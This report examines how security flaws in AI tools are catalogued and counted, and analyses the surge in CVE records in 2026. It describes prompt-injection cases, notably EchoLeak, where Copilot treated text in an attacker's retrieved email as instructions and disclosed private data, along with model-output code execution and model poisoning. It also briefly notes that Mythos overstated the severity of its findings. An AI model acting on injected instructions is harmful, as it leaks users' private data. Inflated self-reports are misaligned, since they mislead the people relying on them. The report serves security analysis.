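NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should almost never have its own CVE record. The company compares hostile prompts to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the application is at fault for passing it an unsafe query. A record should help users find and fix a particular flaw, but a warning that hostile prompts can mislead a model would apply to every model. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify and replace that specific file.

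The CVE Program's AI working group also emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves, according to the October minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group had drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE numbers to problems such as prompt injection.

NVIDIA's argument is convincing for prompt injection in general, but a weakness that affects a whole technology can still have a CVE record. The CVE Program's rules cite records for cryptographic algorithms that became insecure as computers grew more powerful. A developer may also train a new version of a model to resist an attack that worked on the old one, and a record would then give users a reason to upgrade. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it has an interest in whether flaws in models get CVE records.

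The decision also affects the number of records. Products that share the same faulty code share one CVE number, but products that each use another product's feature unsafely when a safe way exists get separate numbers. Ten applications that connect the same model to their databases unsafely could therefore have ten records, while a flaw in the model itself would have one.

### A correct label that leaves out the prompt

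The package spacy-llm connects language models to spaCy, a Python library for analysing text. It builds prompts by filling in the gaps in text templates. In version 0.7.2, an attacker who could insert a crafted payload into a template could make the program run code, according to GitHub's *GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025). Version 0.7.3 fixed the flaw.

The advisory has two weakness labels, CWE-94 for code injection and CWE-1336 for flaws in the software that fills in templates. Both are correct, but neither shows that the template produces a prompt for a language model. Someone counting the labels could not tell this flaw from the same mistake in a program that builds web pages.

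Shifat and colleagues use the case to argue that advisories record the faulty code but not how an attacker reaches it. They say the attacker reaches it through template-based prompts and text the model generates. GitHub's description supports only part of this, because it mentions the template but not the model's output. A program normally fills in a template before sending the prompt to the model, so an attacker who controls the template may not need the model at all.

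### EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted service

The EchoLeak attack (CVE-2025-32711) depended on the model. Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's email and documents to answer an employee's question. If it retrieved an email from an attacker, it could treat text in the email as instructions and disclose private data. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim Labs reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything.

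Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that Microsoft published the record of the Copilot flaw in June 2025 and described the flaw as "Ai command injection". GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* labels the weakness CWE-74, a broad category for injection into any component that uses a program's output. The record also has a tag for services that run only on the supplier's systems, so researchers can separate flaws in those services from flaws that customers must fix themselves.

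A more specific label for prompt injection, CWE-1427, already existed. The GitLab record used it by February 2025, and GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a 2026 flaw in Amazon's toolkit for agents under the same label. A search for CWE-1427 would find those two flaws but miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known cases of prompt injection.

### What 295 advisories have in common

Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 and found 295 matches, which affected 133 packages. One researcher sorted the packages by reading their documentation, and another checked the results. They judged that 84 packages were built around language models, 16 were general tools that such systems often use, and 33 had little or nothing to do with them.

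The weakness labels resemble those of other software. The most common were code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. The researchers found no new type of code-level weakness specific to language models, but their method makes this result likely, because people choose the labels from an existing list and would file a new kind of flaw under the nearest familiar one.

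Two researchers randomly selected 100 of the 260 advisories on packages related to language models. They independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks published by the software-security organisation OWASP. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

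| OWASP category | Meaning | Advisories (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Risk from a component, model or data source the system relies on | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has too much freedom or too many permissions | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes private data | 17 |
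| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts resources or runs up costs | 17 |
| Improper output handling | The program uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the data or the model | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical data a system uses to search text | 1 |

No advisory fell under the other two categories, misinformation and the leaking of a system's hidden instructions. The researchers found more than one risk in 37 of the 100 advisories. Seven of those combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In the typical case, hostile text influences the model, the program accepts the model's output without checking it, and the system carries out the resulting command.

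The most common flaws behind the 44% for supply chain were ordinary ones, such as command injection and missing login checks. They fall in this category because any open-source package can become part of somebody else's software, so the figure does not mean that attackers had tampered with the components. The sample is too small to show whether excessive agency is really more common than prompt injection, since each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

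### Flaws that need a model to take part

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, counted a flaw only if the attack could not work without a language model. They started with 230 open-source components from Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 vulnerabilities recorded for them in three public databases. Five researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations and fixes. They classified 116 flaws as related to language-model systems, but only 41 of those could not be exploited without the model.

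In 20 of the 41, the program ran code or a formula that the model had written. In seven, it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model chose a tool or the tool's settings. In the other seven, the program displayed or processed the model's output unsafely.

These flaws were unusually severe, with 51.2% rated Critical (a CVSS score of 9 or more). That share is 15.5 points higher than for other flaws in language-model systems according to the paper's abstract, but 28.8 points higher according to its main text. Because there were only 41 flaws, the 51.2% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

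About 20% of the advisories in Shifat's study were Critical. Both results can hold because Shifat and colleagues included every kind of flaw in the packages they found, and a small group of severe flaws has little effect on the overall share. Suppose 18 of 100 flaws require a model's involvement and nine of those are Critical. If 11 of the other 82 are also Critical, the overall share is 20%.

The studies' findings about the code are also compatible. Most of the flaws that Ma and colleagues isolated also have familiar labels, but injection makes up a far larger share, with four types accounting for 65.9%.

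The rules for CVE records probably explain some of the severity of the recorded flaws. A flaw that lets a model's output run as code clearly qualifies for a record, but a model that only gives bad answers usually doesn't. Many of the milder failures are therefore missing from the databases that Ma and colleagues searched.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) also found that traditional flaws outnumber attacks on models. Maugeri had AI agents classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 1.05% concerned traditional flaws in software that AI systems depend on, and 0.52% concerned attacks on the AI itself.

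Knowing whether a flaw depends on a model could also help the people who write fixes. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair tool and model, which fixed an average of 25.8% of the flaws that depend on a model, 10.8 percentage points lower than for other flaws in language-model systems. The developers' own fixes for these flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the other flaws. In one failed repair, the tool blocked queries containing dangerous words, including harmless ones. The developers had instead restricted what the database was allowed to do.

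### Other registers

Several other registers cover problems that CVE records omit or describe poorly. ATLAS, from the non-profit MITRE, catalogues ways of attacking AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects model failures, including biased output. The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did.

| Register | What one entry is | Who submits it | Who checks it |
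|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A disclosed vulnerability in a product | A finder or supplier, through an issuer | The issuer |
| CWE | A type of weakness | Anyone | The CWE team at MITRE, with advice from working groups |
| OWASP list for LLM applications | A broad category of risk | Volunteers in the project | The project's leaders and contributors |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique, or a case study of an attack | MITRE, companies and researchers | The ATLAS team at MITRE |
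| AVID | A kind of failure, or a report of one example | Anyone | AVID's editors |
| AI Incident Database | An event, with links to reports about it | Anyone | The database's editors |

The registers count different things, so adding up their entries would make no sense. The OWASP list always has ten entries, however many flaws people find. EchoLeak is a single vulnerability in CVE, while in ATLAS's terms it is an example of a broader technique. The AI Incident Database is not meant for flaws that have neither caused nor nearly caused harm.

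A CVE issuer needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, whereas the AI Incident Database accepts allegations and relies heavily on news reports. An entry in that database therefore does not prove that the AI system was at fault.

Some of the gaps may close. CWE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* describes a group that looks for AI weaknesses missing from the CWE list. Cisco, which has a representative in the group's leadership, says the list's editors have also added AI-related examples to older entries, such as those for SQL injection and path traversal. For model flaws outside the CVE definition, AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes a separate process modelled on CVE, though its author calls the idea mostly untested.

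### Severity scores since April 2026

Organisations often disagree about how severe a flaw is. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (Critical), while the NVD scored it at 7.5 (High), according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*. Both organisations judged that an attacker could expose a lot of confidential data over a network without logging in. Microsoft's score is higher because it also judged that the attack could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data.

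Enginsight's *CVE-2025-25362* shows that the issuer gave the spacy-llm flaw no score, while NIST and CISA each gave it 9.8. OSV's *Vulnerability Database* lists GitHub's advisory at 8.9, just below Critical. GitHub may have used a newer version of the scoring system.

NIST now provides fewer of these second opinions. It added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there". In April, NIST limited its work to priority records and moved the backlog from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can still email NIST to request a score for a particular flaw.

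For AI tools, the effect depends on how widely people use the tool and who issued the record. A flaw like the one in Langflow is a priority because attackers have exploited it. A flaw in a small agent framework probably isn't a priority if no attack is known and no federal agency uses the software. Users then have to rely on the issuer's score. If the issuer gave none, as with spacy-llm, the NVD may have no score from NIST either. CISA fills some of the gap, as in August 2026, when it added an assessment of exploitation and impact to the record for Amazon's agent toolkit.

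Issuers' information varies in quality, as eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) points out. Suppliers also have a reason to play down flaws in their own products, although Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than the NVD did.

The average severity score of AI flaws in the NVD could rise or fall after April 2026 merely because different organisations supplied the scores, so comparisons over time have to allow for this. Searches by product may also become less complete, because lower-priority records may now lack the NVD's lists of affected products. Ma and colleagues found some of their 2,888 flaws through these lists.

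## How many flaws in AI tools have been recorded

For 2024, Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counts four AI-related CVE records, all for prompt injection, while *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company TrendAI, counts 1,583. Fluency left out what it calls secondary tooling, whereas the TrendAI team included even the drivers for the graphics chips that run AI models.

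Two other large counts use different rules. Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* gives 935 flaws for the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. Maugeri found that roughly 2,000 of 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 (about 1.57%) concerned AI.

| | Girnus and colleagues | Kaspersky | Maugeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 2,130 | 935 | About 2,000 |
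| Period | 2025 | April to June 2026 | 2021 to 2025 |
| What counts | Eight product types, from AI agents to graphics-chip drivers | Products that contain or use AI, and plugins for them | Ordinary flaws in software that AI depends on, and attacks on AI itself |
| Data | CVE records | CVE records, GitHub advisories and the Russian BDU database | CVE records |
| Selection | Keyword search, then a check by a language model | No method given | AI agents classify each record |

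### Why the totals differ

TrendAI's figure for 2025 works out to an average of about 530 flaws a quarter, while Kaspersky's implies about 94 in the last quarter of that year. Kaspersky searched more databases than TrendAI, so which databases it searched can't explain its lower number.

TrendAI's full count is nearly six times Kaspersky's, and the choice of products explains much of the gap. Graphics chips and related software make up 51.4% of the records TrendAI collected for 2018 to 2025. TrendAI's category for language-model tools had 756 records in 2025, or 189 a quarter, which is twice Kaspersky's figure.

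Combining the two series gives a misleading trend. Comparing TrendAI's 530 a quarter with Kaspersky's 935 suggests that recorded flaws rose by about three-quarters, rather than tenfold.

Maugeri's total is lower than TrendAI's partly because it covers less of 2025. TrendAI's database has about 119,000 CVE records of all kinds for 2021 to 2024, and 48,000 for 2025. If Maugeri used the same records, his 128,000 would end early in 2025. TrendAI's AI count up to that point would be roughly 3,800, nearly twice Maugeri's. Removing graphics-chip flaws at their average share would cut it to about 1,800. That is close to Maugeri's 2,000, but the match could be a coincidence, because the share of graphics-chip flaws varies from year to year.

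#### How Maugeri's agents classified the records

The agents classified each record as unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, or adversarial AI. They worked in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one agent typically proposes an answer and another criticises it. They then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's list of attacks on AI.

The supply-chain class, which covers ordinary software flaws, had about 1,340 records (1.05%), and the adversarial class had about 670 (0.52%). TrendAI also has a category called "AI supply chain", but it covers only things like package managers and model collections, and has 114 records over eight years.

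Neither Maugeri's abstract nor TrendAI's account of its method gives an error rate. If Maugeri's agents wrongly put 0.5% of the unrelated records in an AI class, about 630 of the 2,000 records classed as AI-related would be false positives.

#### A closer check on one product type

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to files, databases and other software. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched CVE records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "Model Context Protocol" or "MCP". They removed 11 of the 119 results as duplicates or invalid entries.

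Of the remaining 108, 72 had nothing to do with the protocol, because "MCP" also has other meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers and industrial control. Eight mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed. Of the 24 flaws left, 11 were in MCP servers, which give models access to other software; eight were in the client programs that connect to those servers; and five were in toolkits for developers.

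TrendAI counted 95 flaws in MCP servers in 2025 alone. Its classifier may have kept some irrelevant records, or the search by He and colleagues may have missed flaws whose descriptions don't name the protocol.

At least a few of TrendAI's labels appear to be wrong. It lists 102 MCP flaws, 95 from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven must date from 2018 to 2023. But MCP first came out in December 2024, according to He and colleagues.

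### Growth by product type

The table compares TrendAI's records by product type for 2024 and 2025. A record can belong to several types, so the rows don't add up to the total.

| Product type | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model tools and applications | 419 | 756 | +80% |
| AI agents | 74 | 263 | +255% |
| MCP servers | 0 | 95 | New |
| AI supply chain | 26 | 52 | +100% |
| Model security, including model servers | Not given | Not given | +76% |
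| Machine-learning frameworks | Not given | Not given | +52% |
| Graphics chips and AI hardware | Not given | Not given | +22% |
| Data pipelines | Not given | Not given | −11% |
| **All AI-related records** | **1,583** | **2,130** | **+35%** |

The number of recorded flaws in AI agents grew at one of the fastest rates, but language-model tools added more records. They added 337, equal to 62% of the overall increase.

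AI-related records grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, when they rose by 129%, according to figures from Girnus and colleagues. The researchers nevertheless describe 2025 as a "sustained acceleration". They point out that a single audit of TensorFlow, Google's library for building models, caused an earlier jump from 194 records in 2020 to 539 in 2021.

TrendAI has no separate category for coding assistants, but *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, published by the security company Expel in August 2026, gives some idea of their share. Expel was tracking over 1,250 CVE records for products from 50 AI vendors and published figures for ten of those products.

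| Kind of tool | Products | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for building agents and automated workflows | n8n (161), Langflow (121), Flowise (96), LangChain (82) | 460 |
| Personal AI agent | OpenClaw | 102 |
| Libraries and platforms for models | Gradio (54), Hugging Face (39) | 93 |
| Coding agent and related tools | Claude | 50 |
| Gateway to other companies' models | LiteLLM | 35 |
| Program for running models locally | Ollama | 30 |

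These ten products account for about 60% of the records. Expel selected them because there was evidence of exploitation, so the ten products with the most records could account for an even larger share. The exact numbers are uncertain. For example, Expel lists 82 records for LangChain in its table but 55 in its text.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as a flaw in an AI tool. The largest entry, n8n, automates many kinds of work, and AI agents are only one of its uses, so a strict count might leave out most of its flaws. A broad count can grow whenever an existing product adds an AI feature, even if the product's code is no less secure than before.

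### How much of the 2026 rise comes from a few products

Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* attributes over 200 CVE records in that quarter to the agent OpenClaw. If all of them are among the 935, OpenClaw accounts for more than a fifth of the total and about a quarter of the increase since late 2025. Without those records, the count would still have risen nearly eightfold.

Totals for OpenClaw alone vary widely. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, found 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 up to 15 May. Not every advisory has a CVE number, but counts of CVE records differ too. In July, vuln.today's *Openclaw* listed 551, while Expel was tracking 102 in August.

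The timing of the advisories suggests that search effort drove much of the increase. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three waves:

- **31 January to 16 February:** a coordinated audit produced 73 advisories, about four a day.
- **17 to 28 February:** 150 more followed, over 12 a day.
- **March to 15 April:** 247 more followed, about five a day.

OpenClaw's code is unlikely to have become three times worse in mid-February and then recovered.

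The total also depends on whether people count a design mistake once or count each flaw it causes. OpenClaw tried to block dangerous commands by checking their text, but the same command can be written in many ways. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the concentration of flaws in this part of the program, which had 77 advisories, to the assumption that checking the text would be enough. Counting root causes would give a much smaller number.

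The totals also depend on what issuers choose to record. Lbath and colleagues found that six issuers, including GitHub and the security company VulnCheck, supplied two-thirds of the rise in all CVE records in 2026. VulnCheck also issued at least some of OpenClaw's records, including the one in GCVE's *CVE-2026-28475* (2026). An issuer that assigned CVE numbers to a backlog of advisories could add hundreds of records without anyone finding a new flaw. None of the counts above divides AI-tool records by issuer, so it isn't clear how much of the rise comes from issuers' decisions.

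### Growth compared with all CVE records

In 2025, AI-related CVE records grew by 34.6% and all CVE records by 17.9%, according to TrendAI. If AI-related records had grown at the overall rate, there would have been about 1,866 of them, about 264 fewer than were recorded. Their faster growth raised the AI share of all CVE records from 3.9% to 4.4%.

The difference between the growth in AI-tool flaws and the growth in all CVE records was much larger in early 2026. TrendAI's database averaged about 12,000 CVE records of all kinds per quarter in 2025. Lbath and colleagues counted 16,949 in October 2026 alone. Even if every month of the second quarter had matched October, that quarter's total would have been only about four times the 2025 average. Kaspersky recorded a tenfold rise in AI-tool flaws, more than twice that increase. The comparison is rough because Kaspersky uses additional databases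 and its count started from a small number.

Critical flaws in AI tools rose more slowly than the total. EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* gives 119 critical flaws for the second quarter, almost five times the number at the end of 2025. Their share of all AI-tool flaws therefore fell from roughly 26% to 13%. Across all software, Kaspersky's next quarterly report counted about 5,000 critical flaws in the third quarter, 2.5 times as many as a year earlier, according to Lenta.ru's *Искусственный интеллект пришел на помощь хакерам* (2026).

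Girnus and colleagues forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related records for 2026, which now looks too low. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's CVE records had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If AI products had only kept their 2025 share of those records, they would have had over 4,400 by then.

### The missing denominator

These counts can't show that AI tools are less secure than other software or are getting worse, because that would require a rate, such as flaws per line of code or per hour of searching.

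Suppose researchers spend 10,000 hours on a program with a million lines of code and find 100 flaws, while others spend 200 hours on a program with 50,000 lines and find 20. The second program has a fifth as many recorded flaws, but it has four times as many per line, and researchers found them ten times as fast. It is probably in worse condition, though a ranking by number of CVE records would make it look much safer.

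The number of installations indicates how many users a flaw could affect. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet. Dividing that figure by the 602 advisories gives one advisory for about every 830 copies, but this ratio doesn't measure the quality of the code. Every copy of the same version has the same flaws, so the number of advisories per copy would fall if more people installed the program, even if no flaws were fixed.

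Knowing how many hours people spent searching for flaws would be especially useful, because the attention that AI tools receive has changed so much. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for AI infrastructure. Girnus and colleagues expected this to lead to more findings in such products, since earlier additions to the contest had usually led to a surge. But companies seldom publish how long they searched, and independent researchers may not keep track.

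A count also gives a harmless flaw the same weight as one that attackers use. Expel found evidence of exploitation for only 4.2% of the records it tracked, or about 50. Its definition of exploitation includes published demonstrations and a high predicted risk of attack, so attackers may have used fewer of these flaws.

Researchers could compare the security of AI tools and other software by giving the same team equal time to test programs of similar size and purpose, some with AI and some without. They could then repeat the test on later versions to see whether the tools were improving.

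## The rise in all recorded vulnerabilities in 2026

The number of CVE records for all software was also rising fast while the count of flaws in AI tools grew. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives totals within about 1% of these. Both sets of totals come from the CVE Program's public list, so their agreement confirms the counting but doesn't show that the list itself is accurate.

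| Month | Records in 2025 | Records in 2026 | 2026 relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 times |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | 1.4 times |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | 2.6 times |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 3.5 times |
| September | 4,312 | 14,924 | 3.5 times |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 4.0 times |
| **January to October** | **39,360** | **88,841** | **2.3 times** |

The number of recorded vulnerabilities barely grew in January, and about 91% of the extra records appeared after April. An explanation that applies only to the early months therefore accounts for little of the rise.

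### Forecasts that proved too low

In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit organisation, forecast a median of 59,427 vulnerability records for 2026, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June, FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000. By Epoch AI's count, the total passed that number in September. If November and December match October, the year will end at about 123,000 records, above the top of the February range.

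The June forecast extrapolated the trend in daily records up to 30 April, before most of the rise. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), by one of FIRST's two forecasters, gives the monthly figures. Gamblin expected 5,784 records in October, about a third of the actual number. He had warned that the forecast could be too high, because growth might slow once issuers had cleared their backlogs.

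News reports in June, such as *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026), said that records were running 46% above the earlier forecast. That percentage comes from a baseline of 43,757 records for the year, which Gamblin uses, not from the median of 59,427 that FIRST published. The first four months brought 20,293 records, close to a third of that median, so the median was about right until the end of April.

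### How much of the rise comes from AI

Vulnerability records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. This increase equals about 4% of the rise in all records. Lbath and colleagues counted a record if its credits, or a list from an AI company or software vendor, named an AI system or its operator.

The 4% is a minimum, because 57% of the 2026 records name no finder, and people who used AI may credit only themselves. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck gave a much higher estimate, telling The Register that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing" (reported in Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). This is an informed judgement rather than a count. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited 442 records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

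The share of records naming an AI finder also stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026, while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. If AI caused most of that growth and people credited it as often as before, the share should have risen. But people may have stopped mentioning AI as its use became routine. Stenberg says AI now plays some part in every report to curl, but few CVE records would show this.

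#### Issuers that publish more records

Six issuers accounted for two-thirds of the rise: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. Some of their growth comes from cataloguing. According to Gamblin, GitHub published 785 records in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly because it was giving CVE numbers to existing advisories. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other issuer has claimed, went from 26 records to 837.

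Together, these two issuers added 4,339 records, about as many as the net rise in all records over those four months. Among the other issuers, increases and declines roughly cancelled out. Gamblin concluded that software had not suddenly become less secure and that the catalogue was covering more of it, which fits the spring figures well. But he wrote in May, and the rise since then is about ten times larger. Lbath and colleagues don't divide the later growth among the six issuers, so it isn't clear how much backfilling continued.

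Another Epoch AI series (2026) counts only High and Critical flaws from 21 large vendors and open-source organisations. It helps separate discovery from cataloguing because it leaves out VulnCheck and GitHub's records for other people's projects. The highest monthly count before April 2026 was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, so GitHub's and VulnCheck's backlogs can't be the main cause of the rise in all recorded vulnerabilities.

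More organisations can also now issue CVE numbers, which Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, lists as one reason for the growth. But this gradual change could hardly have quadrupled the monthly total between January and October, and new issuers often take over work that others used to do. More than 400 issuers now cover specific products. Records from MITRE, which handles many flaws that other issuers don't cover, fell by 29% in the first four months as companies assigned their own numbers.

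#### Vendors that search their own code

Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing at most 1.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most so far from using AI to find vulnerabilities, because they already had access to their code and something must have made searching it more productive.

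SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reports that Microsoft's July update fixed 622 vulnerabilities, with another 427 in Chromium, the open-source base of several browsers.

A vendor can also change its policy on what to record. After the Linux kernel project began issuing CVE numbers in February 2024, it assigned them to thousands of bug fixes, and its totals jumped without any new method of searching. Totals can also understate the number of flaws, because one record can cover several. Mozilla published 176 records from January to April, yet Mythos alone found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 that spring. Some records for those flaws may have appeared later, but many of the flaws probably shared a record.

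AI-assisted searching is probably the largest cause of the rise since April. It explains why the increase reached every class of vulnerability and about two-thirds of the largest issuers within a few months, and why vendors' own records grew fastest. The timing also fits, since Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and had used it to find flaws before then. But Epoch AI notes that such announcements may also have made more people interested in looking for flaws, and nobody has the data to estimate what percentage of the rise AI-assisted searching caused.

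### What changed and what did not

Lbath and colleagues also compared how severe and how old the flaws were, who found them, and how quickly they were fixed and attacked. Coverage varies widely between these measures.

| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated High or Critical | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October | Records with a severity score |
| Severe flaws at least ten years old, per month | 2025 rate | 6 to 11 times that rate from July to October | Most Linux kernel records, but 2% to 3% of others |
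| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 | Records that name a finder (43% in 2026) |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% in 2025 | 70% | Records that name a finder |
| Median days from report to fix | 96 to 119 each year since 2016 | In the same range | 1,417 of 14,738 Zero Day Initiative advisories |
| Median days from CVE record to KEV listing | 2 to 5 each year since 2022 | In the same range | Flaws listed within 90 days, with records up to mid-July |
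| Median days from CVE record to public attack code | 1 to 2 each year since 2020 | 5 | Three public sources of attack code |

#### Severity

The researchers used the issuer's severity score where it existed, then CISA's, then the NVD's. A change in who publishes records doesn't fully explain the increase. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the share rated High or Critical still rose by about four points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. It was 57% in July to October 2026, 11 points higher than in 2025. Epoch AI's monthly figures show a similar change, from about 44% of scored records in 2025 to 57%.

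Records that name an AI finder had about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers. AI might still account for part of the increase in severity, if people used it without saying so. Exaggerated scores could also account for some of the increase. Mythos overrated the severity of nearly a third of its valid findings, and an issuer in a hurry might accept a model's rating.

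Epoch AI's count of new Critical vulnerabilities, the most severe category, fell from 1,814 in August to 1,610 in October, while its count of all new vulnerabilities rose by 39%.

#### Old flaws and new finders

Lbath and colleagues measured a flaw's age as the time between the release that introduced it and the fix. Most of the increase in old, severe flaws reflected the rise in all records. Old flaws also grew as a share of the records with a known age, by 6 to 9 percentage points, as one would expect if AI were finding flaws that earlier searches had missed. However, very few records outside the Linux kernel have a known age, so the result may not hold for most software.

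The growth in finders is further evidence that searching has become easier. The number of different people and groups credited grew by a factor of 2.6, while the number of records naming a finder grew by a factor of only 2.1. The share of credits going to first-time finders fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then jumped in 2026. A finder counts as new if no earlier record since 2018 lists the same name, so some may be experienced people using a new name or working for a new company.

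#### Time to fix

The median time to fix hardly changed in the Zero Day Initiative's advisories, but this measure would be slow to show that vendors were falling behind. Many vendors probably plan their work around the programme's 120-day deadline, even when they could finish sooner. The median also covers only flaws that the vendor fixed, so it might not change if vendors fixed the same number as before and left thousands more waiting.

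The median for the most recent six weeks was 148 days, the highest in the series and well above the deadline. This may be an early sign of strain, but the figure comes from only 28 fixed cases.

The record is better for Chrome, whose public bug tracker shows that its developers took a median of 50 days to fix outside reports from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They fixed reports that named an AI finder in 16 to 26 days. Chrome probably isn't typical, because it has far more staff than most projects and outside maintainers fix only a low share of bulk AI reports.

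### Whether attacks are coming faster

In every year from 2022 to 2026, between 24% and 30% of the flaws in the KEV measure entered the catalogue on or before the day their CVE record appeared. Neither this share nor the median delay shows a trend. But the 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July, to leave time for attacks to become known. More than half of the 2026 records published by the end of October appeared after that, so the measure leaves out the fastest part of the rise.

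The KEV date is the day CISA listed a flaw, which may be well after the first attack. If nobody detects attacks on a flaw, it never enters the catalogue.

#### Mandiant's negative number

Lbath and colleagues note that the security company Mandiant reports a very different trend. Mandiant measures the average time from the release of a fix to the first observed attack. This fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days by 2023, and Mandiant estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the fix was released.

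Mandiant counts days from the fix, whereas the KEV measure counts them from the CVE record. Mandiant also uses the mean, which a few extreme cases can change a lot. Suppose attacks on four flaws began 2, 3, 4 and 5 days after the fix, and attacks on a fifth began 49 days before its fix. The mean is −7 days, while the median is 3 days.

Mandiant's figures are therefore consistent with the steady median in KEV. They are also poor evidence about AI, because most of the fall had happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, and the series ends before the 2026 surge.

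#### Speed and number

The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the usual delay stays the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. According to the group's figures, reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*, attackers exploited 141 of the flaws it tracked from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month.

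VulnCheck's data support the same conclusion. Cornelißen reports that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, so with twice as many records, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

In June, FIRST found that total disclosures had increased but dangerous ones had not, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). FIRST counted a flaw as dangerous if attackers had used it or if a statistical model put the chance of exploitation above 10%. Gamblin expected less than 1% of new records from GitHub and VulnCheck to meet this test. His data ended in April, so they don't cover the summer.

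#### Two readings of the steady delay

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchanged times. Defenders may be handling more flaws, and more severe ones, as quickly as before. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't capture. The researchers say they can't yet distinguish between these explanations from the records.

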